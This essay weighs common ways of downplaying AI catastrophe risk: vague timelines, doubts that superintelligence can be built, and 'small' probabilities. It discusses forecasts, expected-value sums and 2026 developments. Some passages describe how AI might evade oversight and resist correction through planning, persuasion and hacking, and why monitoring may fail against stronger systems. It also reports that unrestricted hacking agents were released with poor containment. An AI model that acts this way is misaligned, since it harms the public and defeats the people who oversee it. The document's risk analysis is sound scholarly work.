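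The panel's reason is relevant because the core worry is about systems that pursue goals, but the word "imminent" is a problem. Dafoe and Russell listed Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who had pointed to the danger, and knew of none who had called superintelligent AI imminent. In an article reposted by the site gotcha!, Russell, one of the most prominent worriers, said he agreed with the panel's sentence, though he questioned whether its outlook was too rosy. A newspaper reader who took the sentence to mean that experts saw no threat would have drawn a conclusion the panel had not established.

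The panel had reason to limit its finding to the near term. It had been asked to consider the next 15 years in a typical North American city, and it was answering what it called "the more fantastic predictions" in the popular press. The physicist Max Tegmark, who runs an institute concerned with such risks, objected in the same article that the panel may have been too quick to dismiss the effects of unforeseen technological shifts. GeekWire, covering AI100's second report in 2021, recalled that the panel had also warned in the first that fear and suspicion of AI would get in the way of making it safe.

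Horvitz's slides list "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" among the 2009 panel's longer-term findings, although he and Selman had called the panel "overall skeptical" in 2009.

### When the work has to start

All these statements leave out how long preparation takes. A date can't tell anyone whether to wait until somebody subtracts that from it:

> latest safe start = earliest plausible arrival − time that preparation takes

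The "earliest plausible" date depends on how much risk of being unprepared a person would accept. If the most they would accept is 10 per cent, it is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 10 per cent. That is a high limit for a danger on this scale.

Suppose a researcher thinks superintelligence is as likely to arrive within the next 30 years as after, and sees a 10% chance of it within 12. She also thinks it will take 15 years to work out how to control it and get companies and governments to adopt the results. If she plans for it to arrive in 30 years, that work can start 15 years from now, but if she plans for 12, it should have started three years ago. She can therefore say truthfully that superintelligence is probably decades away and that the work is already late.

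The added risk from waiting can also be estimated. If people start preparing today, they finish in year 15. Assuming the probability climbs evenly between her two figures, the chance that superintelligence arrives before they finish is about 17%. If they wait 15 years, as the median seems to allow, they finish in year 30, the median itself, and the chance is 50%. Each year of delay therefore adds about two percentage points. Whether that matters depends on what superintelligence would do to an unprepared world. If it caused a catastrophe one time in twenty, and preparation would have prevented it, each year of delay would add roughly a 1 in 900 chance of catastrophe.

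A sceptic can dispute any of these inputs. If preparation takes three years instead of 15, the work can wait nine years. If the 10% date is 25 years off, it can wait ten years even if preparation takes 15. Someone who argued for either figure would have reasons for thinking the work less urgent, but "decades away" specifies neither the preparation time nor the 10% date.

Nobody knows how long preparation will take, but some of the people closest to the technology say that important parts of it have not been done. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow it down deliberately. They asked the US government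 to support an international effort to build those tools. International agreements and ways of verifying them tend to take years to develop. However, the signatories were self-selected, and "could be close", like "not soon", gives no date.

### Too early to be useful

The best defence of waiting is that safety work done too early may be wasted. Ng made this argument alongside the joke about Mars, telling Splinter that evil AI was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively. If superintelligence will run on methods nobody has invented, safeguards for today's methods may not fit it, and the people who built them could have spent those years on something else.

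A critic in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 online discussion ("UFAI" is unfriendly AI), objected that Ng had illustrated the point with a problem on which early work is obviously absurd. Ng still had to show that AI safety resembles that problem. Some safety work may not depend on the machine's design. Dafoe and Russell note that Norbert Wiener clearly stated the central problem, of a machine that pursues badly specified objectives, in 1960, and that nobody had solved it by 2016. They took this as a reason to work on it without delay. A sceptic could take the same 56 years as evidence that working early doesn't help much, and we can't tell from the history alone which view is right.

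If Ng is right that useful work can't begin until the design of superintelligence is known, there may be little time to prepare before it arrives. If preparation takes longer than that, people will be unready even if waiting was sensible. His argument would still justify not working on the problem today, but it would offer no reassurance about the risk.

Anyone who says it is too early to worry about AI risk should be able to say what would show that the time had come. Etzioni later did so in an article summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*. He listed "canaries", or warning signs that human-level AI was approaching. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and success at limited versions of the Turing test. He thought that passing the full test would come too late to serve as a warning. This article improves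 on his 2016 one because in it he says what would change his mind.

The canaries help only if they collapse early enough. If a researcher needs 15 years, a canary that collapses five years before superintelligence gives the warning ten years too late. One argument in the forum post supports Etzioni. Engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before self-driving cars and AI doctors could enter everyday use, so some preparation would happen in the ordinary course of business. Whether those solutions would work on a much more capable system is, according to the post, a separate question.

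### How the forecasts have moved

If "not soon" is based on what researchers expect, it should change when their expectations do. The dates they predict have moved a good deal over the past decade or so, both earlier and later.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that Bostrom's 2014 book cited a survey with a median date of around 2040–2050. A larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers gave a date of about 2062. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the next two surveys in that series, which gave 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The newest figure comes from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and practised forecasters, who answered in April and May 2026. Their median was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such predictions can be scored.

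| Year asked | What the forecasters were dating | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | about 27–38 |
| 2016 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | about 2062 | 46 |
| 2022 | The same | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | 2050 | 24 |

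The surveys used different definitions and asked different people, so the 2026 figure doesn't show that researchers have become slightly more cautious since 2023. None of the milestones is superintelligence. Still, the two latest medians were each 24 years away at the time of the survey, just inside the 25 years that Etzioni treated as foreseeable. The researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave a 10% chance of reaching their milestone by 2027. If that happened, any preparation that took more than four years would have had to start before they answered.

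A median forecast can hide wide disagreement. Writing about the 2016 survey on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander noted that several experts were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. He had heard many people say that no serious researcher saw any chance of it before 2050, and the survey showed they were wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that researchers give substantially different dates when the question is worded differently, that optimists about the field may be more likely to respond, and that nobody has a track record in predicting AGI.

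People do have track records on shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, yet his own numbers were also too low. We can't infer when superintelligence will arrive from 18 months of fast progress, since the last steps may be the hardest, but that progress is a reason to take less comfort from a late median forecast.

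Some forecasters now publish revised dates every few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028. One reason was that the length of software tasks AI can complete seemed to be doubling every four months, not every five and a half as he had previously estimated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again by August. These forecasts may well be wrong, but readers will be able to check them and can see why they changed.

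Early forecasts can be as vague as late ones. Lee's article is mainly about the *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual review, whose last prediction for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027". The prediction gives a date but doesn't define AGI, so if an impressive system appears in 2027, the investor can claim success and critics can deny it without either being clearly wrong.

### Gary Marcus in September 2026

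On 10 September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, published one of the most prominent recent statements of this kind, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, had told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) answered that neither Cooper nor the reader needs to worry about that scenario. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He describes superintelligence as "not true yet, though presumably true eventually".

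The essay partly passes section 1's first test, which is whether the speaker gives a number or a date. Its full title ends "by 2030", so readers can check the claim in 2031. But the title denies that AI *will* kill everyone by then, whereas Coxon had said that it might. Someone who gave extinction by 2030 a 10% chance could agree with the title and still be terrified. The body of the essay replaces the date with "anytime soon" and "eventually", which nobody can check.

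Marcus does give a reason. He argues that even if a hostile superintelligence existed, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human, and he has never seen the people who predict this do so with any sophistication. He says they know nothing about war, though they are in effect predicting one. This is a fair challenge, but it bears much more on extinction than on permanent loss of control, which would not require killing everyone. It also has little to do with timing. If a superintelligence couldn't wipe out humanity, that would be as true in 2130 as in 2030, so the reassurance would not need a date.

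The challenge also suggests that a convincing account of how extinction would happen might change his mind about it. For "anytime soon," a reader would instead want to know what a machine would have to do before Marcus dropped the phrase.

He tells readers not to worry about one scenario, but according to the essay's subtitle, AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks. Less than a month later, Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported him calling for more regulation and arguing that self-policing by companies was not enough. So the essay is not a hedged dismissal of AI's dangers in general, and stronger regulation might reduce the risk from superintelligence too.

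The essay still does not say when to start preparing for the superintelligence that Marcus expects eventually. He argues that a decade of warnings has mainly enriched the AI companies, and he criticizes the people giving those warnings because none of the safety work they funded has produced a demonstrated, working solution to the core problem. But if ten years and perhaps a billion dollars have not been enough, preparation probably takes a long time, and the latest safe time to start is earlier than "not anytime soon" suggests.

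## "Superintelligence is unlikely": dismissal by doubting the technology

A researcher can also play down AI risk without mentioning a date, by doubting that anyone will ever build superintelligence. People who say "superintelligence is unlikely" may have any of four doubts in mind:

- Superintelligence is impossible.
- It is possible, but people will probably never build it.
- Current methods will not produce it.
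- It would not have the powers that people fear.

The argument fails when a speaker defends one of these claims but draws a conclusion that depends on another. For example, many experts think language models alone will never become superintelligent. It doesn't follow that there is no need to worry, because somebody may build superintelligence by other means.

### What would support each doubt

Anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible needs a reason why machines must stop near the human level. Human brains show that a physical system can reach that level, and nobody has found a law of nature that keeps a machine from going further. In a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) had so far seen "no intrinsic obstacles" to building robots that match or exceed human performance.

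Other sceptics call the idea of superintelligence incoherent, because intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers this with an analogy from a half-serious 2017 paper. Size isn't a single quantity either. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is longer than a person but narrower, yet everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. The analogy answers the charge of incoherence, at least when the gap between machine and human is large enough, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a superintelligence.

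If superintelligence really were impossible, the core worry from section 1 would lose much of its force.

The claim that superintelligence is "possible but improbable" covers every route to it: bigger versions of today's systems, methods people have yet to invent, and methods AI might discover. It also needs a time span. Sceptics often neither address all these routes nor give a time span. Arguments that AI poses an existential risk have problems with evidence too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on that risk and found bold claims that often lacked support, including speculative calculations of catastrophe.

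Doubts about current methods are easier to test, because researchers can study the weaknesses of existing systems. These doubts are also less reassuring, because they no longer apply once someone finds a better method.

Doubts about how much power a superintelligent system would have are more about obstacles in the world than about the system itself. Even a brilliant system would need money, equipment, permissions and people's cooperation, and its intelligence might not be enough to get them. The title of The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, sums up this argument. If sceptics could establish it, they would have an excellent reason for calm, because the argument would hold even if superintelligence arrived next year.

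### The 76 per cent

For the same 2025 report, AAAI surveyed 475 people. About a fifth were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. TechSpot reported that 76% thought "scaling up current approaches" (adding more computing power and data) was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun had recently expressed the same doubt about language models to the news agency AFP, according to Fortune (2025).

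The result is good evidence that many researchers doubted the industry's main strategy at the time, but the 76% may describe fewer than 475 people because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 31% took the questions on robotics, for example. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic (built on explicit rules and logic).

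The question was about one method, scaling, so the answers are not estimates of danger. A respondent can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect AGI. Suppose she gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2050 and thinks that, if it fails, some new method has a 60% chance of doing so by then. She would tick "unlikely", but her overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 68%.

Researchers who doubt scaling can still worry about AI. Stuart Russell criticised the vast investments in scaling when *New Scientist* asked him about the survey. He also co-chaired the report's chapter on ethics and safety, which quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Other answers to the survey also sound cautious. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier surveys that 77% of the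 AAAI respondents put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that a smaller but notable group wanted to halt AGI research until people know how to fully control such systems.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most developed case for these doubts is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a 15,000-word essay by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades.

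Narayanan and Kapoor argue that technologies spread in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage limits how fast the technology can spread, and a more capable model removes few of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim, and found that most still ran on decades-old statistical techniques. They also contrast AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but this took over two decades because mistakes on real roads hurt people.

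They separately argue that safety depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people keep gaining power from their tools, including AI. They think people can keep control of advanced AI through audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system may access, without first working out how to give it the right goals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

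Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does well on section 1's tests. They decline to give probabilities, but they give extensive grounds for their view and say what would count against it. In a footnote in the guide, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. They also recommend that governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can absorb unforeseen shocks. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

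The weak point of their argument is that it describes what they call the "median outcome". As with dates, the median is a poor guide to what people should prepare for. They propose resilience for worse outcomes, which is a good answer to disasters from which people can recover. But resilience helps against permanent loss of control only if it works before control is lost.

The paper's title is easy to quote as a hedged dismissal. A legal scholar who reviewed the paper on Jotwell predicted that people would misinterpret the label, and the guide has to explain that it does not mean "nothing to see here, move along".

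### The replies

The AI Futures Project first objects that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong adopters. It argues that hospitals are slow to buy approved diagnostic systems, but individual doctors can start using ChatGPT immediately. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix serious uses with trivial ones. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

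AI risk, though, depends less on how fast doctors adopt AI than on how fast AI companies, governments and armed forces do. AI companies are expert users of their own systems and face little regulation. If AI speeds up research inside a company, AI could become far more capable before most of the economy has adjusted to the previous version.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and restricted access can work while AI is close to human level, but doubts they would hold against something much more capable, just as a good password stops an ordinary thief but not a determined intelligence agency. So the argument about control depends on whether AI will far surpass human level, and the two sides start from different answers to that question.

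Narayanan's treatment of self-improvement has changed in emphasis. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor said they had written little about it because the bottlenecks lie outside the machine, and because the field was nowhere close to it anyway. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He took the possibility seriously but was not especially worried about it. By late September, in a note on new figures from Anthropic, he called a fully closed loop of self-improvement the point at which human control "can break", and a better target for regulation than limits on computing power. It would therefore be unfair to cite him now for the view that there is nothing to regulate, though he still thought that such a loop need not lead to superintelligence.

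### Cal Newport's fairy tale

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, whose interview prompted Gary Marcus's essay in section 3, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post. According to Forlini (2026), it drew over 150 million views within two days. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was appalled and explained why in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026).

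The title suggests that superintelligence is impossible, but the essay is more careful. In a few lines, Newport writes that nobody knows how to build such machines, that "we don't even know if they're possible", that many key innovations are missing, and that scaling language models "won't be nearly enough". These doubts aren't equivalent. If nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, nobody can justifiably call it a fairy tale, and the missing innovations are reassuring only if they arrive slowly.

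AI companies answer that last claim by saying that AI will find the missing innovations itself. Newport calls this a "warmed-over" version of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s, and a way to avoid technical details. He gives none of his own at this point. The idea's age doesn't count against it, and people can now measure whether AI can do AI research.

Surprisingly, he wants outside intervention against OpenAI and Anthropic. He cites hacking attacks in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By his account, OpenAI had removed restrictions from many AI agents and let them loose with poor containment because it wanted to do well on a hacking test. He expects such behaviour to cause more "cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but he thinks the harm is serious and entirely avoidable.

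In his companion essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport asks companies to stop racing to make hazardous agents more powerful and suggests that Congress step in. These agents have hacking tools, a language model without its usual safeguards, few checks on their actions, and days to run without supervision. Someone who fears superintelligence could support most of what he asks.

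Newport minimises AI risk, sometimes with more confidence than his reasons support, but his essay isn't a hedged dismissal. His case for intervention rests on reckless conduct, and it would be even stronger if he were wrong about superintelligence. Readers who remember only "fairy tale" from the essay will miss that case, as newspaper readers once missed Eric Horvitz's call for precautions.

The Hugging Face attack also poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. The guide says that risks materialise when companies deploy AI, "not when it is developed". According to Newport, the harm came from an experiment during development, before any customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting an agent to the internet is already a kind of deployment. But then deployment can happen inside a laboratory within hours, and the fact that hospitals and courts adapt slowly offers little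 protection against it.

### The record of 2026

In October 2025 Simon Coghlan, one of the five experts in section 1, doubted superintelligence partly because language models lacked a reliable capacity for logical understanding. That doubt is much weaker now. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis, the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month that an internal Anthropic model had settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. Computer proof checkers confirmed the argument.

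The results show that these systems can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. It is less clear what they mean for the 76% of respondents who doubted scaling. Proof checkers are symbolic programs, so a respondent who expected progress to need symbolic methods could argue that the results partly support that view. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a machine can check a proof quickly and discard any number of failures, whereas a new drug or an economic policy takes years to test. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same contrast between chess and driving, and success in mathematics does not refute it.

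They also made a directly testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't exactly acting against one's own interests, so the result doesn't strictly contradict the prediction. But the broader idea behind it, that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, now looks much more doubtful. This matters because persuasion is one way intelligence might turn into power.

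The evidence on self-improvement is newer and harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI shared each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated on or led over 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

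Anthropic measured itself, using its own model as the rater. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but this outside check has settled little so far. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

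Narayanan argues that even if the 26% figure is accurate, we could infer little from it about an intelligence explosion, because handing tasks to AI is not the same as speeding up progress. He points to programming, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet products ship only moderately faster and the gains for users are unclear. He expects people to keep the parts of research that are too vague to hand over as tasks, and he expects those parts to limit the pace. This is a serious argument, and the zero for full autonomy fits it. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months fits it less well, because it suggests that the number of tasks too vague to hand over is shrinking fast. In any case, Newport can no longer treat AI-led AI research as merely an old story.

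Doubts about reliability also remain. A notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes work in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. An agent that usually succeeds but sometimes fails badly is a poor substitute for a human worker. But unreliability is less reassuring as a safety argument, because people may fail to control a system they can't predict.

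### Does dangerous AI have to be superintelligent?

Newport compared giving long-running agents hacking tools to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. People can want those tools taken away without believing in superintelligence. "You don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm," he writes, and people can also misuse AI that isn't superintelligent.

Even loss of control, the core worry, does not require superintelligence in the strict sense. To resist correction, a system would need to beat its overseers at only a few things, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, and could be far worse than them at others. Proof that AI will always have gaps would therefore rule out strict superintelligence, but not loss of control.

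The argument that intelligence isn't power also implies that an AI system could be dangerous without being superintelligent. If power is what counts, a mediocre system that controls an electrical grid is more dangerous than a brilliant one with no access to anything. People decide how much access to give these systems, and companies and armed forces have strong reasons to give them a great deal.

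Still, the sceptics are right that it matters whether AI stops short of superintelligence. People have a better chance of noticing and undoing the mistakes of a system that is no cleverer than they are, as the AI Futures Project accepts. For such a system to cause extinction or permanent loss of control, something else would probably have to go wrong too, such as people handing over authority they can't take back, or thousands of copies failing in the same way at once. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive therefore has good reason to lower their estimate of AI risk, but still has to estimate how likely those other failures are.

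## "The chance is small": dismissal by probability

Researchers who do estimate how likely such failures are will often call the chance of catastrophe "small" instead of giving a number. The word also implies that the chance is low enough to ignore, which doesn't follow from its size alone. People can reasonably ignore a 1% chance of rain, but not a 1% chance that their car's brakes will fail on the way to work, because the harm would be much greater.

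### When a small chance is worth acting on

Apart from the probability, the decision depends on how much is at stake, how much of the risk a precaution would remove, and what the precaution costs. A precaution is worthwhile when

> probability × share of risk removed × loss > cost

About eight billion people are alive, so a 5% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would amount to 400 million expected deaths. The table repeats this calculation for two lower estimates. It also gives the most it would be worth paying for a precaution that removed one hundredth of the risk, valuing a life at $1 million, well below the figure American regulators use.

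| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected deaths avoided by removing a hundredth of the risk | Most the precaution is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 4 million | $4 trillion |
| 0.38% | about 30 million | about 300,000 | about $300 billion |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 8,000 | $8 billion |

A $10 billion research programme with that effect would be a bargain if the chance were 5% or 0.38%, but not quite worth the money if it were 0.01%. People might call all three chances small, though the largest is 500 times the smallest.

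A low estimate matters much more when the precaution is expensive. Suppose a long international pause in AI development would cost $10 trillion in lost growth and remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 5%, the pause would avoid 40 million expected deaths, a benefit worth $40 trillion, or four times the cost. If the risk is 0.38%, it would avoid about 3 million, a benefit worth $3 trillion, or less than a third of the cost. So a person who puts the risk at 0.38% can reasonably oppose the pause, but can't use the same figure to argue against paying for research.

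All these sums are rough. They leave out future generations, and they don't fit a permanent loss of control that left most people alive. The cost side is uncertain too, because delaying AI might also delay cures for diseases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) approaches the problem from that side and asks how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner should tolerate in exchange for faster growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.)

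People seldom discuss how much of the risk a precaution would remove, though this matters as much as the probability. When Andrew Ng said he didn't know how to work productively on evil AI, he was in effect putting that share near zero. If he was right, no probability would be high enough to justify spending money on precautions.

### "Ridiculously high" and "only around 5%"

Eric Horvitz, whose remark about "a low, small chance" appeared in section 2, thought the risk was low but wanted people to work on it anyway. In the same interview, which Slate Star Codex quotes, he doubted that a virtual receptionist like the one he was building could lead to something that takes over the world. According to the interviewer, he compared this to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. He and Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, later argued in print for research on the risk. Microsoft's *Artificial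 intelligence is raising concerns* quotes them as saying that computer scientists must keep investigating a possible loss of control "even if we judge the risks to be very small" and distant.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in September 2026 that he put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high". *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, took the remark from video testimonies by current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected the testimonies, so they don't represent the staff as a whole. Nanda was judging 10% against the risks people accept from other technologies, and by that standard he was plainly right, since no regulator would license an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance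 of killing everybody on board.

Press coverage sometimes changes the meaning of a survey figure. The median estimate of 5% that Niusha Shafiabady cited (section 1) means that at least half of the researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. One reporter wrote instead that "only around 5%" of researchers were worried, mistaking a probability for a share of researchers. This made a widely held concern look like a fringe view.

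If five researchers give estimates of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%, for example, the median is 5%, but three of the five estimates would justify a good deal of precaution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build superintelligence, cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if somebody built AI that could outperform people at every task. That is nearly eight times the share in the press report, and it counts only people whose estimates were at least as high as Nanda's.

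### Multiplying the ifs

Many people who call the chance small have an argument for it. For AI to cause a catastrophe, they point out, several things have to happen one after another. For example:

1. People build AI that matches human ability.
2. That AI, or a successor, becomes far more capable than people.
3. It pursues goals that its makers did not intend.
4. It resists when they try to correct it.
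5. They fail to stop it.

If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. A story can sound believable at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. But the result is very sensitive to the inputs, and with 80% at each step it rises to about 33%.

The roboticist Alan Winfield (2014), in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, explained how people come to forget the early steps. He asked readers to suppose that somebody invents faster-than-light travel within the next 100 years, and then to imagine him describing the nightmares its misuse might cause. He said they would end up wanting to stop all research on faster-than-light travel, though they had no reason to expect its invention. He thought worry about the singularity rested on the same mistake. This is a useful warning about vivid scenarios,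 but the comparison makes the first step seem less plausible than it is, because faster-than-light travel conflicts with known physics and human-level AI, as section 4 noted, doesn't.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more recent version of the argument in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, on Overcoming Bias. He writes that arguments for "apocalypse soon" require "a coincidence of way too many unlikely factors" to seem plausible to him. He doesn't say how low he puts the probability, but he concludes that it is much too early for strong regulation. He would still support cheap measures that help in many different futures, such as insurance against robots taking most jobs and a requirement that companies train AI inside secure operating systems. His position is consistent with the decision rule above, since a low probability can justify a cheap precaution but not an expensive one.

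The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, did put numbers on the steps. He used three: computers reach human intelligence within 100 years, they rapidly make themselves far more intelligent than people, and this transforms the world beyond recognition. For each of the first two he thought a reasonable person could say anything from 10% to 90%, and for the third anything from 20% to 90%. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.2%, and multiplying the highest gives just over 70%. Nielsen stressed the lower end. Even somebody who took the most sceptical reasonable view at every step would be left with one chance in 500 that the human era ends within a century. (His singularity need not be a catastrophe, so the chance of disaster would be lower still.)

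One of Nielsen's readers objected that the number of steps is arbitrary. If you split the last step in two and give each half the same 20% to 90%, the range for the pair falls to between 4% and 81%, although nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen had already replied to a similar comment that splitting a step makes no mathematical difference, because the chances of the two halves must multiply to the original figure. That is correct, but the reader is right that people tend not to work this way. Someone unsure about a step will often give it a middling number, so their answer falls as they list more steps, and they can reach almost any total by listing enough of them.

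A second problem is that the steps are correlated, because the same facts make all of them more or less likely. Suppose a researcher thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of the five steps has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five gives 3%. But the chance of all five is about 30%, because they have a 59% chance of all happening if AI is hard to control. To avoid this mistake, she would have to estimate each step assuming the earlier ones had already happened, which is hard to do when the earlier ones seem far-fetched.

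The list also describes only one way for a catastrophe to happen. Section 4 mentioned others, such as people handing over authority they can't take back, which doesn't require the second step. Extra routes can raise the total a great deal. One scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)*, "Nothing Ever Changes", uses one input of 20% and three of 10%. Multiplying all four would give 0.02%. The paper's total is 0.38%, which is what the same numbers give if two of the 10% inputs are alternatives, either of which is enough.

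A pessimist can use the method just as easily. For AI to turn out well, developers might have to notice the problem, solve it in time, apply the solution, persuade their rivals to apply it too, and keep it in place. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance of a good outcome is only 33%. The result depends heavily on which outcome is split into steps. Using the method fairly would require adding up the probabilities of the main routes to disaster and comparing the total with that for the main routes to safety.

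### The forecasting tournament

The most thorough attempt to replace "small" with a number is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists, and then debated in mixed groups before forecasting again. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

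The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. The gap also appeared for other risks, but it was widest for AI. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

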